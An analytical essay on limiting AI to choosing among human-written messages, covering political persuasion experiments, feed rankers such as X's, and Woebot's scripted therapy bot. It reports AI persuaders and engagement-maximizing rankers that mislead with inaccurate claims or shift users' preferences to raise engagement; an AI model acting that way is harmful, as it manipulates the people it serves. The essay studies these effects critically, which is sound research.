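A shortage of data would explain why extra traits brought no benefit. Suppose 10,000 people test 20 ads, so that 500 people see each one. If the model divides people into three groups by party, about 167 people in each group see each ad. If it also divides them by sex, three age bands and three levels of education, there are 54groups with about nine people per ad in each, which is too few to tell which ad works best.

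The 70% figure is an average, and the advantage of targeting varied a lot. On immigration, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeted ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best overall ad. In a further experiment, where the model chose which issue to talk to each person about, targeting worked no better than showing everyone one well-tested ad, although both strategies beat showing untested ads. The percentage also doesn't measure how much opinion changed. If the best overall ad moves support by three points, a 70% improvement adds 2.1 points, but if it moves support by half a point, the improvement adds only about a third of a point.

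Harukawa used a model to match five existing ads attacking Joe Biden to American voters. Among 586 people who had no party allegiance and hadn't yet voted, matching raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered the intention to vote for him by 7.1 points. Partisans hardly changed. The effect is large for so little selection, since picking one of five ads takes at most 2.3 bits. But the comparison was with a random ad rather than the best one, which makes the result look better than Tappin's, and the small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

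A selector can also do harm with messages whose writers meant well. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) reports an experiment that used a model's predictions about individuals to match them with messages in favor of climate protection. The matched messages worked better than a message with broad appeal only among people who already supported climate protection. When people saw messages that the model predicted they would dislike, their support fell by more than the well-matched messages had raised it in others. An opponent of climate policy could therefore reduce support for it using only its supporters' arguments.

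### An AI that writes its own replies

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied AI systems that were not limited to messages people had written. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a typed conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

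One of their methods was best-of-n, in which the model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. Choosing among 12 replies takes 3.6 bits, so an average conversation of seven turns involved about 25 bits of selection. With open models, best-of-n raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points. The effect of a small version of Llama rose from about six points to about nine, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

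With the leading commercial models, the same method added only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write very similar replies each time, so the reward model has little to choose between. Messages by many different people presumably differ more than 12 drafts from one of these models, so selection may work fairly well on human writing. However, the campaign ads that Hewitt studied varied only modestly.

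Changing what the models wrote mattered as much as choosing among their replies. Instructing them to present facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose.

| Change | Points of persuasion | Accurate claims, percentage points |
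|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on persuasive past conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama to make up information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The reward model scored replies only on the expected change of opinion, but the replies it chose contained more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. In the last row of the table, asking for invented facts produced more errors but no more persuasion, which suggests that falsehood wasn't what persuaded people. Lower accuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the AI moved opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

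### People against AI

Early comparisons found that AI had no persuasive advantage over people, and a system that argued against professional debaters couldn't match them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with current models across 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

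| Persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament tested selection among people. It began with 1,154 online workers, and 87 of the best took part in the main experiment, which is about 3.7 bits of selection. They were 2.5 points more persuasive than ordinary workers, though they also had more practice and better pay. Selecting harder wouldn't have closed the gap with AI. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. This looks like the quality ceiling that Wentworth described.

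The AI seems to have exceeded that ceiling because of its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Across all the groups of people and AI models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

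The AI also persuaded people to give more real money than human canvassers did. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with having an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

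Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any visible effect on a new decision about donating.

### What the restriction takes away and what it leaves

The reported effects are a poor basis for ranking these methods because the studies measured different things. Upworthy measured clicks by people browsing a website. Tappin and Harukawa measured what Americans thought after seeing a video, but used different comparison ads. The conversation studies measured what British participants thought after being paid to consider an argument for at least nine minutes, which few voters would do unprompted. A weak effect on millions of readers can also matter more than a strong one on a few thousand. The experiments are more useful for identifying which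 abilities an AI would lose if it could use only messages that people had written.

Limiting an AI to messages that people wrote would stop it from writing a message to suit each reader, but such tailoring seems to add little persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, giving the AI information about the person added only 0.43 points on average. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no benefit. GPT-4 messages written to suit the reader had an effect of 4.83 points, compared with 6.20 for general ones, a difference that could easily be chance. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* is more favorable to tailoring, and estimates that matching political ads to personality would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But it counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad as persuasive, whether or not they changed their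 minds.

Tailoring has surprisingly little effect, given the large effect of targeting existing ads in Tappin's main experiment. This may be because a human-made ad usually makes one kind of argument, so its effect depends on who sees it, whereas a language model's general message may already include something that appeals to everyone. If so, a selector that matches people with existing messages recovers much of the persuasive effect that a ban on tailoring would remove.

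The loss of back-and-forth conversation could be more serious. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one comparison and 52% more persuasive in another. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over a single general message, but it was a smaller study and all its effects were only about 2.5 to 4 points, so the larger experiments are better evidence. However, a system with a big enough archive could hold a conversation of sorts by picking a stored reply at each turn. It would do worse when somebody raised a point that no stored reply answered.

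The restriction is mainly meant to prevent an AI from using new arguments. The slowed-down AI could still invent any argument, but it only tied with coached debaters. If it found arguments that people couldn't have found, they added too little to detect. This is reassuring about the models in the experiment, but the topics were familiar British policy questions on which people had presumably already made most of the good arguments. The researchers had also told the models to rely on facts and evidence, not to search for weak spots in human reasoning. A more capable system might find something that these models didn't.

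The restriction might leave in place the AI's main advantage, its ability to send many claims quickly. The human persuaders had to type every message during the conversation, because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text. An AI with an archive of human-written facts could send 300 words of them in under a second, and do so repeatedly. Choosing 37 claims from an archive of 1,000 takes about 224 bits, even ignoring their order, compared with two bits for choosing an Upworthy headline. None of these experiments tested such a system, but if people are persuaded by the number of claims, it could be far more persuasive than any of the people who wrote its material. Limiting the length and speed of messages might then protect readers more than restricting who writes them.

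People can check an archive before anyone uses it, which is a clear advantage. Fact-checkers could review 1,000 stored claims and remove the false ones, whereas a model that writes its own replies keeps producing new claims to check. Since false claims didn't seem to persuade people any better than true ones, removing them might not make the system much less persuasive. But it could still mislead people with one-sided true claims, as in the example of the bridge reports.

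## Social media feeds that only rank what people post

Social media companies run the largest systems that choose among human-made options. A feed ranker selects which posts each person sees and in what order, but it doesn't write any of them. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of those posts. The ranker makes a new choice for each user every time they open the app, whereas Upworthy's software looked for one headline that would suit everybody.

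### How a ranker orders posts

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) released much of the code behind its main feed. Twitter said that users were posting about 500 million tweets a day. Whenever someone opened the feed, software selected about 1,500 candidate tweets, on average half from accounts the person followed and half from strangers. A neural network then estimated ten probabilities for each tweet, such as the chance that this user would like it, repost it or reply to it. The software multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results and put the tweets with the highest totals first. Further rules kept the feed varied and mixed in ads. The whole process ran about five billion times a day.

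The weights determine which posts the ranker favors. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics relayed an early reading of the released files, in which a reply was worth 27 reposts and a like was worth half a repost. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. Counted in reposts, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135, or about 0.2. An insulting post about the user's football team has only a 2% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a repost, but a 3% chance of a reply, because the user may well want to argue. It scores about 0.8, four times as much as the photo.

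The company soon changed the weights, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University notes that platforms do this often. The formula also gave a high weight to the chance that a user would mark a post as uninteresting. It multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, so the proxy reflected the company's income as well as the user's reactions.

Other platforms work similarly. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes a first stage that cuts up to millions of items to about 500. X released newer code in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). X's notes on a later version describe a ranker built on Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. The ranker still predicts engagement and adds up weighted predictions.

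Choosing the top post from 500 million takes up to 29 bits of selection, compared with about two for an Upworthy headline. Choosing and ordering the first ten posts from 1,500 candidates takes up to 105 bits. Much of this selection goes into finding posts in the right language and on subjects the user cares about, which few people would object to.

### Why a ranker might gain by changing its users

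A ranker can raise engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent, by finding posts that suit its users or by changing the users to suit the posts. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy, because more posts cater to them or because people who have them react more strongly. A ranker trained to maximize engagement over a long period will score better by moving people toward those tastes, whether or not anyone intended this. The machine with two buttons and a fixed reward budget gained from later presses in the same way.

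Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users valued a post more the closer it lay to that direction. All users started near 130 degrees. They behaved more predictably around 80 and 270 degrees, so a ranker could earn more engagement there. Their tastes could drift toward whatever they expected the feed to offer. At each step, the ranker could pick only one of six mixes of posts. Over ten steps, its choices amount to at most 26 bits of selection.

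The table shows how much the posts that users chose were worth to them, judged by three different sets of tastes.

| Ranker | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term ranker got the most engagement by moving users' tastes into one region of the circle. The posts they ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original tastes. The short-term ranker wasn't rewarded for planning this shift, but it pushed users the same way, less strongly. Scoring a system one step at a time, as Armstrong recommends for oracles, removes the incentive to steer people but doesn't guarantee that their tastes stay the same.

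The penalty in the last row uses what Carroll and colleagues call safe shifts, which are changes in taste that designers trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the feed showed random posts, which stands in for having no ranker. The system then maximizes

engagement + ν₁ × (value by original tastes) + ν₂ × (value by tastes after a random feed),

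where the designers choose ν₁ and ν₂. An imitation constraint keeps a system's behavior near that of people, whereas this penalty keeps the people near where they would have been.

The penalized system got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalized long-term ranker. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to agree. The penalized system also scored far higher on the sum of the three values, 16.05 against 6.33. They had trained it to maximize that sum, so the higher score shows that the training worked, but not that the sum is a good measure of anyone's welfare.

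More usefully, the method worked without access to the users' true psychology. When the researchers trained the penalized ranker on a model that had learned only from records of what users saw and chose, it did nearly as well, with a sum of 15.52. But they had designed the simulation so that it rewarded manipulation, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. It is still unknown whether real tastes have regions like those at 80 and 270 degrees.

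Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that a random feed is the wrong standard because people have preferences about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A feed that brought about this change would help that person, but the safe-shift penalty would count against it. They suggest that a ranker could predict how a post would change someone and ask permission before showing it. They admit that the ranker might then influence which preferences people want to have.

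In another model, a ranker can move people without planning anything. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move toward posts they like and away from posts they dislike. If p is a person's taste and q is a post, both written as directions, the new taste points along

p + η × (p·q) × q,

where p·q measures liking on a scale from −1 to 1 and η is how impressionable the person is. Suppose η is 0.1 and somebody likes a certain kind of post only a little, at 0.1. After seeing it ten times, they like it at 0.25. After 25 times it is 0.74, and after 50 it is above 0.99. A ranker that kept showing almost anything mildly agreeable would soon report excellent results and could claim to have found what the person wanted all along.

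Dean and Morgenstern also show how to keep users' tastes roughly stable by mixing posts whose effects on those tastes cancel out. This works only if the pool of posts is varied enough, so a ranker that chooses among human-made options depends on what people have written, even when it is designed to do no harm.

### What happened when people on X switched feeds

Measuring such effects on real people is harder. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 finished the study.

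Before the study, about three quarters of the participants used the ranked feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the study could measure the effect of turning the ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 |
| Giving priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
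| Calling the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from people who stayed on their existing feed. All the differences in the middle column, and none in the last, are statistically significant. The opinion shifts come from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, so the margins of error are wide. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for instance, could be anywhere from about one point to ten. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the opinion shifts.

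Posts by conservatives were about 20% more likely to appear in X's ranked feed than in its chronological feed, and posts by liberals were about 3% more likely. Posts by political activists were 27% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and posts by news organizations were 58% less likely. All of these posts came from X accounts, and the ranker only changed their proportions.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of a reversal to people having followed conservative activists whom the ranker showed them. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so turning the ranking off wouldn't remove these activists' posts. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

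The explanation is plausible, but no group in the study switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one and back. Gauthier and colleagues infer the lasting effect by comparing different people, and those who had actively chosen a chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways that surveys miss. The researchers found that age, education and similar traits don't account for the asymmetry, but they can't rule out personality.

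The ranked feed in the experiment also included posts from strangers, which the chronological feed left out. People who switched to it therefore got both a larger pool of posts and an algorithm choosing among them, and the results can't show how much each contributed.

### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no change in attitudes

By contrast, an experiment three years earlier, run with Meta's cooperation, found that switching users to chronological feeds did not significantly change their political knowledge, their views on issues or their feelings about the other party. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to these feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content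 there. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends.

The X experiment suggests the best explanation for why Guess and colleagues found no effect. They only turned ranking off, and that had no effect on X either. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents, made a similar point when the results came out. By the fall of 2020, she said, thousands of users had already joined huge groups, which would have filled a chronological feed with the same kind of material (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

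The two studies' findings also differ less than their headlines do. Both found no effect on feelings toward the other party. The X study found effects on people's views about policy priorities and current events, which may be less firmly held than their party loyalties.

In *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, Savchuk (2023) reports the view of Neil Malhotra, one of the study's lead researchers, that political attitudes are "very sticky". Malhotra adds that when a feed gets duller, people go elsewhere, perhaps to cable television or another equally divisive forum. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) reports that people with chronological feeds did spend more time on TikTok and YouTube, and still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds. Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the project, told Marketplace that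 the results might have been different over two years instead of three months, or at a quieter time than a presidential election.

The comparison group was also a problem. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes. They found that the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during the period of the changes. If both figures are about right, a feed with Facebook's ordinary ranking would have contained only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

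This weakens any claim that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the emergency changes would have made the two feeds differ more in how much misinformation they showed, and attitudes still didn't differ. It also shows how little outsiders can know about a selector whose owner can change it at any time, even during an experiment.

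### Engagement compared with what users say they want

Defenders of a ranker can reply that it only gives people what they like. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they asked 806 Twitter users about two sets of tweets: the first ten that the ranker would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users saw both sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

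Users liked the ranker's choices only slightly better than tweets shown in order of arrival, by 0.06 standard deviations. When the tweets were about politics, they liked the ranker's choices less, by 0.18. So engagement was a passable proxy for what people said they wanted on most subjects, but a bad one on politics. The ranker's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. After reading them, users thought somewhat worse of those opponents.

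People don't always know what they want, and someone might say no to an angry tweet and still be glad to have read it. But Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranker kept people on the site longer, which was the measure the company was selecting for.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that each user said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan. Nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Selecting for what people say they want may therefore make their feed more comfortable but not improve their opinion of their opponents. Breaking ties in favor of non-hostile tweets made the third feed much less hostile without tilting it further toward the user's own side.

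The pool of tweets limits what this result can show. Half of the 20 tweets were included because they scored well on engagement, and few of those may have been civil tweets from the other side. A platform that ranked all its posts by stated preference might find more of these.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test of post order alone in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that reordered each feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of contempt for democracy or for the other party, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four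 of these signs.

After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved all hostile posts far down the feed for half of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. The first experiment did not change the option set, since anyone who scrolled far enough would still reach the hostile posts.

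Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. The effects may be smaller or briefer than that comparison suggests, because the margins of error allow for anything from almost nothing to about four or five degrees, and the final survey came the day after the experiment. Anger and sadness also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts while people were scrolling, but not in the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

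The extension moved down about 85 posts per user per day in the first experiment and added only about 11 in the second, yet the effects were about the same size. This may be partly because it put the added posts where people would see them, while people would have missed many of the demoted posts anyway. A selector can change how someone feels about a feed by changing only a small part of it.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that showing people fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement, and they conclude that any effect would be small. However, people in the group that saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts instead of 5.0% and reposted 0.5% instead of 0.7%. Chance could easily explain these gaps, but a company would notice them if they were real.

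### Whether the law separates the ranking from the posts

These experiments treat the order of posts as a cause separate from their content. American courts have had trouble doing the same, because a 1996 law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2023, two judges in California ruled differently in lawsuits that accuse social media companies of addicting children by design. A federal judge allowed some claims, such as those about weak parental controls, but held that Section 230 barred claims about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement, on the grounds that choosing what to show is part of publishing it. A state judge allowed a negligence claim on the theory that the harmful features affected children regardless of what the posts said.

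The state judge's theory fits the two-button experiment, where no content could account for the machine's influence. It fits feeds less well because the effect of Piccardi's extension depended on what the posts said. Reordering holiday photos in the same way would presumably not have changed anyone's politics.

### People write what the ranking rewards

A feed's ranking can also change what people post, because they want readers and can see what does well. In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor posts that it expected to start conversations, and gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that political parties in Europe had complained to the company that the change pushed them toward attacks. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result.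 This is the parties' own account, and politicians have other reasons to go negative, but the parties had little to gain by falsely admitting that they had done so.

Competition can produce this even when nobody likes it. In a simple model, a hundred writers compete for one reader's attention, and each can write a calm post or an angry one. Writing an angry post takes effort or self-respect, which the writer values at, say, half a percent of the reader's attention. If all the posts are calm, each writer gets 1% of the attention on average. But the ranker puts any angry post above any calm one, so the first writer to turn angry gets all the attention, and the others follow. Once all 100 are angry, each gets 1% again but has also lost the effort or self-respect, and anyone who goes back to writing calmly gets no attention. The writers are all worse off, and the reader has no calm posts left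 to choose.

How strongly a system selects affects what it will have to select from later. Suppose the ranker instead picks posts at random but makes an angry one 1.2 times as likely to appear as a calm one. The first writer to turn angry goes from 1% of the attention to about 1.2%, which is too small a gain to make anger worthwhile, so everyone stays calm. If an angry post is three times as likely to appear, the first writer gets about 2.9%, which is enough for writers to start turning angry.

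The quantilizer's bound assumes a fixed base distribution, but writers can change what they post in response to the feed. Suppose one post in 10,000 is a vicious lie and a 0.01-quantilizer picks what to show. At most one in 100 of the posts it shows will be a vicious lie, which is 100 times the rate in ordinary human posting. If writers notice that such lies do well and make them 100 times as common, the same limit allows every post shown to be a vicious lie.

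Publishing the formula may speed this up. Anyone who learns that a reply is worth 27 reposts has a reason to write posts that people will want to correct. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis, such gaming is a risk, but platforms can detect it and design rankers that resist it.

The field experiments can't measure this, because people in both groups read posts by writers who had spent years learning what a ranked feed rewards. Milli and colleagues note that the true long-term effect of ranking could therefore be larger than the gap they found between the two feeds. The same holds for the experiment on Facebook and Instagram, where the chronological feed was full of posts that people had written for the ranked one.

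### AI-written posts in a human-made pool

Writers who adapt to a ranker used to be limited by their typing speed and their ideas. With a language model, one person can write 1,000 versions of a post in an afternoon, publish them from several accounts, see which ones rank highest and ask the model for more like those. The ranker still only orders what others have posted, and the language model may have no information about the readers. But together they search for new messages that influence people and deliver the most effective ones, which the restriction was supposed to prevent.

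The quality ceiling that Wentworth described, set by the most extreme item in the pool, is reassuring only if the pool is fixed or grows at a human pace. When anyone can add machine-written options, the worst item can be as bad as the best available model can make it. Best-of-n keeps bizarre candidates rare by drawing them from a model of human text, but a feed lacks this protection because anyone who finds a bizarre text that works can post it as often as they like.

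A platform could try to admit only posts that people wrote. Checking that an account belongs to a real person isn't enough, since that person can paste in AI-written text. In the study that compared human persuaders with AI, researchers disabled pasting during conversations, which was practical for a few thousand paid participants. Disabling it on a social network would annoy people who draft their posts elsewhere, and users could still retype AI-written text by hand.

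Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and on a large feed even a low error rate produces many of them. Twitter reported 500 million posts a day in 2023. If a fifth of them were machine-written, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of human posts would miss 10 million machine-written posts a day and flag 4 million human ones. To avoid the false flags, the platform would have to let more machine-written posts through.

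It is also unclear which posts should count as human-made. A person may have a model translate a post, fix its grammar, or turn three notes into a paragraph and then change one word. Most of these should count if the purpose is to ensure that someone has read the post and stands behind it. But a rule meant to keep out text that a search has optimized against human judgment should exclude a post picked from 1,000 machine drafts, even if a person picked, read, approved and signed it.

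An archive of posts from before a fixed date avoids most of these problems. Nearly everything that people posted before 2020 is free of text from modern language models, and nobody can now add to it. But a feed that showed only old posts would have no current news or new posts from friends, so few people would keep using it. A platform could instead accept posts only from writers it knows and trusts, but this would make it more like a newspaper and remove most of what people use a social network for.

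## Mental health chatbots limited to text written by clinicians

A therapy app can run on a small library of text that its own staff have written and checked. Woebot, a chatbot that launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, worked this way until its maker closed it in 2025. It led people through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches patients to notice and question the thoughts behind a low or anxious mood. The company chose the restriction for safety and later ran a trial that measured some of its drawbacks.

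### How Woebot picked its replies

Woebot ran each typed message through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Woebot Health (2024) lists five things the classifiers looked for: the user's problem, their mood, what they were doing, whether they had strayed from the question, and language that might signal danger. In the company's example, a user worries that their coworkers don't like them. Woebot replies that this sounds like anxiety and a relationship problem, and asks whether that is right. The classification determines which part of the script comes next.

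Writers trained in CBT and similar methods produced every line, and clinicians reviewed each one. For programs intended for clinical use, raters also judged how closely whole conversations resembled good treatment. This partly addresses the problem of individually approved lines doing harm in combination. Woebot's script was a complicated decision tree. Reviewers can follow the paths through a tree, but they could never check every order in which a machine might arrange separate sentences.

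If the classifiers distinguished a few dozen kinds of problem, they chose from about as few options as one of Armstrong's short answer lists contains. They also learned from examples that people had labeled, so their training, unlike the two-button machine's, didn't reward them for changing what a user did later.

### Why the company refused generated text

In early 2023, Woebot Health explained why its bot would not compose its own sentences. Language models make things up in an authoritative tone, which is a risk in any medical setting. Some had called users bad people, and Bing's chatbot had told a journalist it loved him and tried to convince him that his marriage was unhappy. The company argued that calling someone a bad person can do as much damage as bad advice, because it confirms what many people already fear about themselves.

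A script prevents such remarks, provided the reviewers do their job. The company also warned that an AI should aim at clinical improvement rather than at holding people's attention, and gave social media as an example of what goes wrong. Social media feeds did their damage by ranking posts that people had written, so the warning applies to scripted bots too, since they can also select human-written text for the wrong goal.

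Suppose the library has two approved replies for a lonely user at midnight. One suggests going to bed and calling a friend in the morning, and the other invites the user to write more about the feeling. Either could be right for some users. A selector that maximizes time spent in the app would send the second reply to nearly everyone, and reviewers couldn't detect this problem by reading the two replies.

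### How well scripted bots work

In Woebot's first trial, college students either used the bot for two weeks or received only information. Depression fell more among the Woebot users, by about 0.44 standard deviations, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies. At that effect size, the average user does better than about 67% of the comparison group. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

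Two larger reviews compare scripted bots with more flexible ones. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 trials with 5,686 participants. The table gives the improvement over control groups, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

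| Review and symptom | Scripted bots | Language-model or "AI-based" bots |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| Du and colleagues, anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Gong and colleagues, depression | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.81) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.76) |
| Gong and colleagues, anxiety | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44) | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.39) |

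Neither review found a significant difference between scripted bots and language models, but neither can rule out a large one. Du and colleagues had only three studies of language models for depression and five for anxiety. Their direct comparison for anxiety is compatible with anything from language models being better by 1.31 standard deviations to their being worse by 0.26. They also couldn't show that scripted bots help more than self-help books.

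The "AI-based" group in the review by Gong and colleagues includes bots that use machine learning to interpret what people type. A bot like Woebot, with a classifier and a script, might therefore belong in it, so the group's results don't isolate the effect of generated text. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Their estimates for scripted bots may be higher than Du's because they included only people who already had symptoms, while Du also accepted studies of healthy people, who have less room to improve.

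*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of studies in adolescents and young adults, reports the most favorable result for selection. It compares retrieval-based bots, which pick a stored reply, with bots that follow fixed rules and bots that generate text. Retrieval-based bots had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression. Generative bots had a potentially large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. These comparisons are between different trials, so differences in the users or the exercises could explain the ranking.

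### The same bot with and without generated text

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a more direct comparison, run by Woebot Health. For two weeks, 160 adults used one of two cut-down versions of Woebot without knowing which they had. One version was scripted. In the other, a language model wrote some of the replies, and other software screened users' messages and checked each generated reply before sending it.

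| | Scripted | Partly generated |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the bot described correctly, according to the user | 69% | 98% |
| Satisfaction score | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Score for bond with the bot at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Exchanges per person | 342 | 267 |

The gap in the first row is the clearest measurement of the scripted design's drawbacks. Users described a little over three problems each on average. If errors were independent, a user who described three problems would have a 67% chance of being misread at least once with the scripted version and a 6% chance with the other.

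People liked the two versions about equally, and most in both groups believed they had the generative one. Symptoms fell in both groups with no difference between them, but the trial was too small to detect a modest difference and lasted only two weeks, which is very short for therapy. Woebot Health suggests that CBT doesn't require the bot to understand perfectly, because users examine their own thoughts. A wrong guess may even seem considerate if the bot asks whether it has understood.

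Some of the gap may come from the classifier rather than the script. The trial didn't test a version in which a language model reads the user's message and then picks a written passage. That would keep every word under review and might recover much of the lost understanding, though a fixed set of passages still couldn't describe an unusual problem in its own terms.

The last row of the table suggests that engagement can be a misleading measure of quality. A company that judged the two versions by how much people typed would have preferred the scripted one, which understood them less well. Some of the extra exchanges may have been people correcting its mistakes, though the trial was too small to settle such comparisons.

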